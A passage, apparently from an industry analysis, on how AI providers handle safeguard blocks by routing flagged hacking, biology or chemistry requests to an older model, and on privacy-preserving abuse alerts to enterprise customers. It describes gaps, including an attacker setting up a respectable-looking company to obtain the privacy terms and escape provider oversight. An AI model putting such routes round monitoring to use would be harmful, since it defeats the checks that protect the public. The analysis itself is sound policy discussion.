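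Providers can soften the effect of mistakenly blocking a legitimate request. When a safeguard on Fable 5 blocks a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the request can go to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures cited by Forrester. A hospital pharmacist who asked about a poison would usually still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and nobody would have to read the question. This works for a single suspicious request but is less useful when the suspicion is about an account's behaviour over a month.

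Both companies' schemes work best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login details have been stolen wants to know, has the logs, and can cancel the credentials within minutes. The same applies when an employee misuses the model against the bank's wishes. But if the customer is the attacker, it receives the full alert and has a reason to ignore it, while the provider gets only a category and a severity. The provider would then have to either cut off a paying customer based on a classifier's output or keep serving an attacker it had been warned about. Vetting customers before they get these privacy terms reduces the risk, and both companies limit the terms to "eligible" organisations, but a careful attacker could set up or buy a respectable-looking company.
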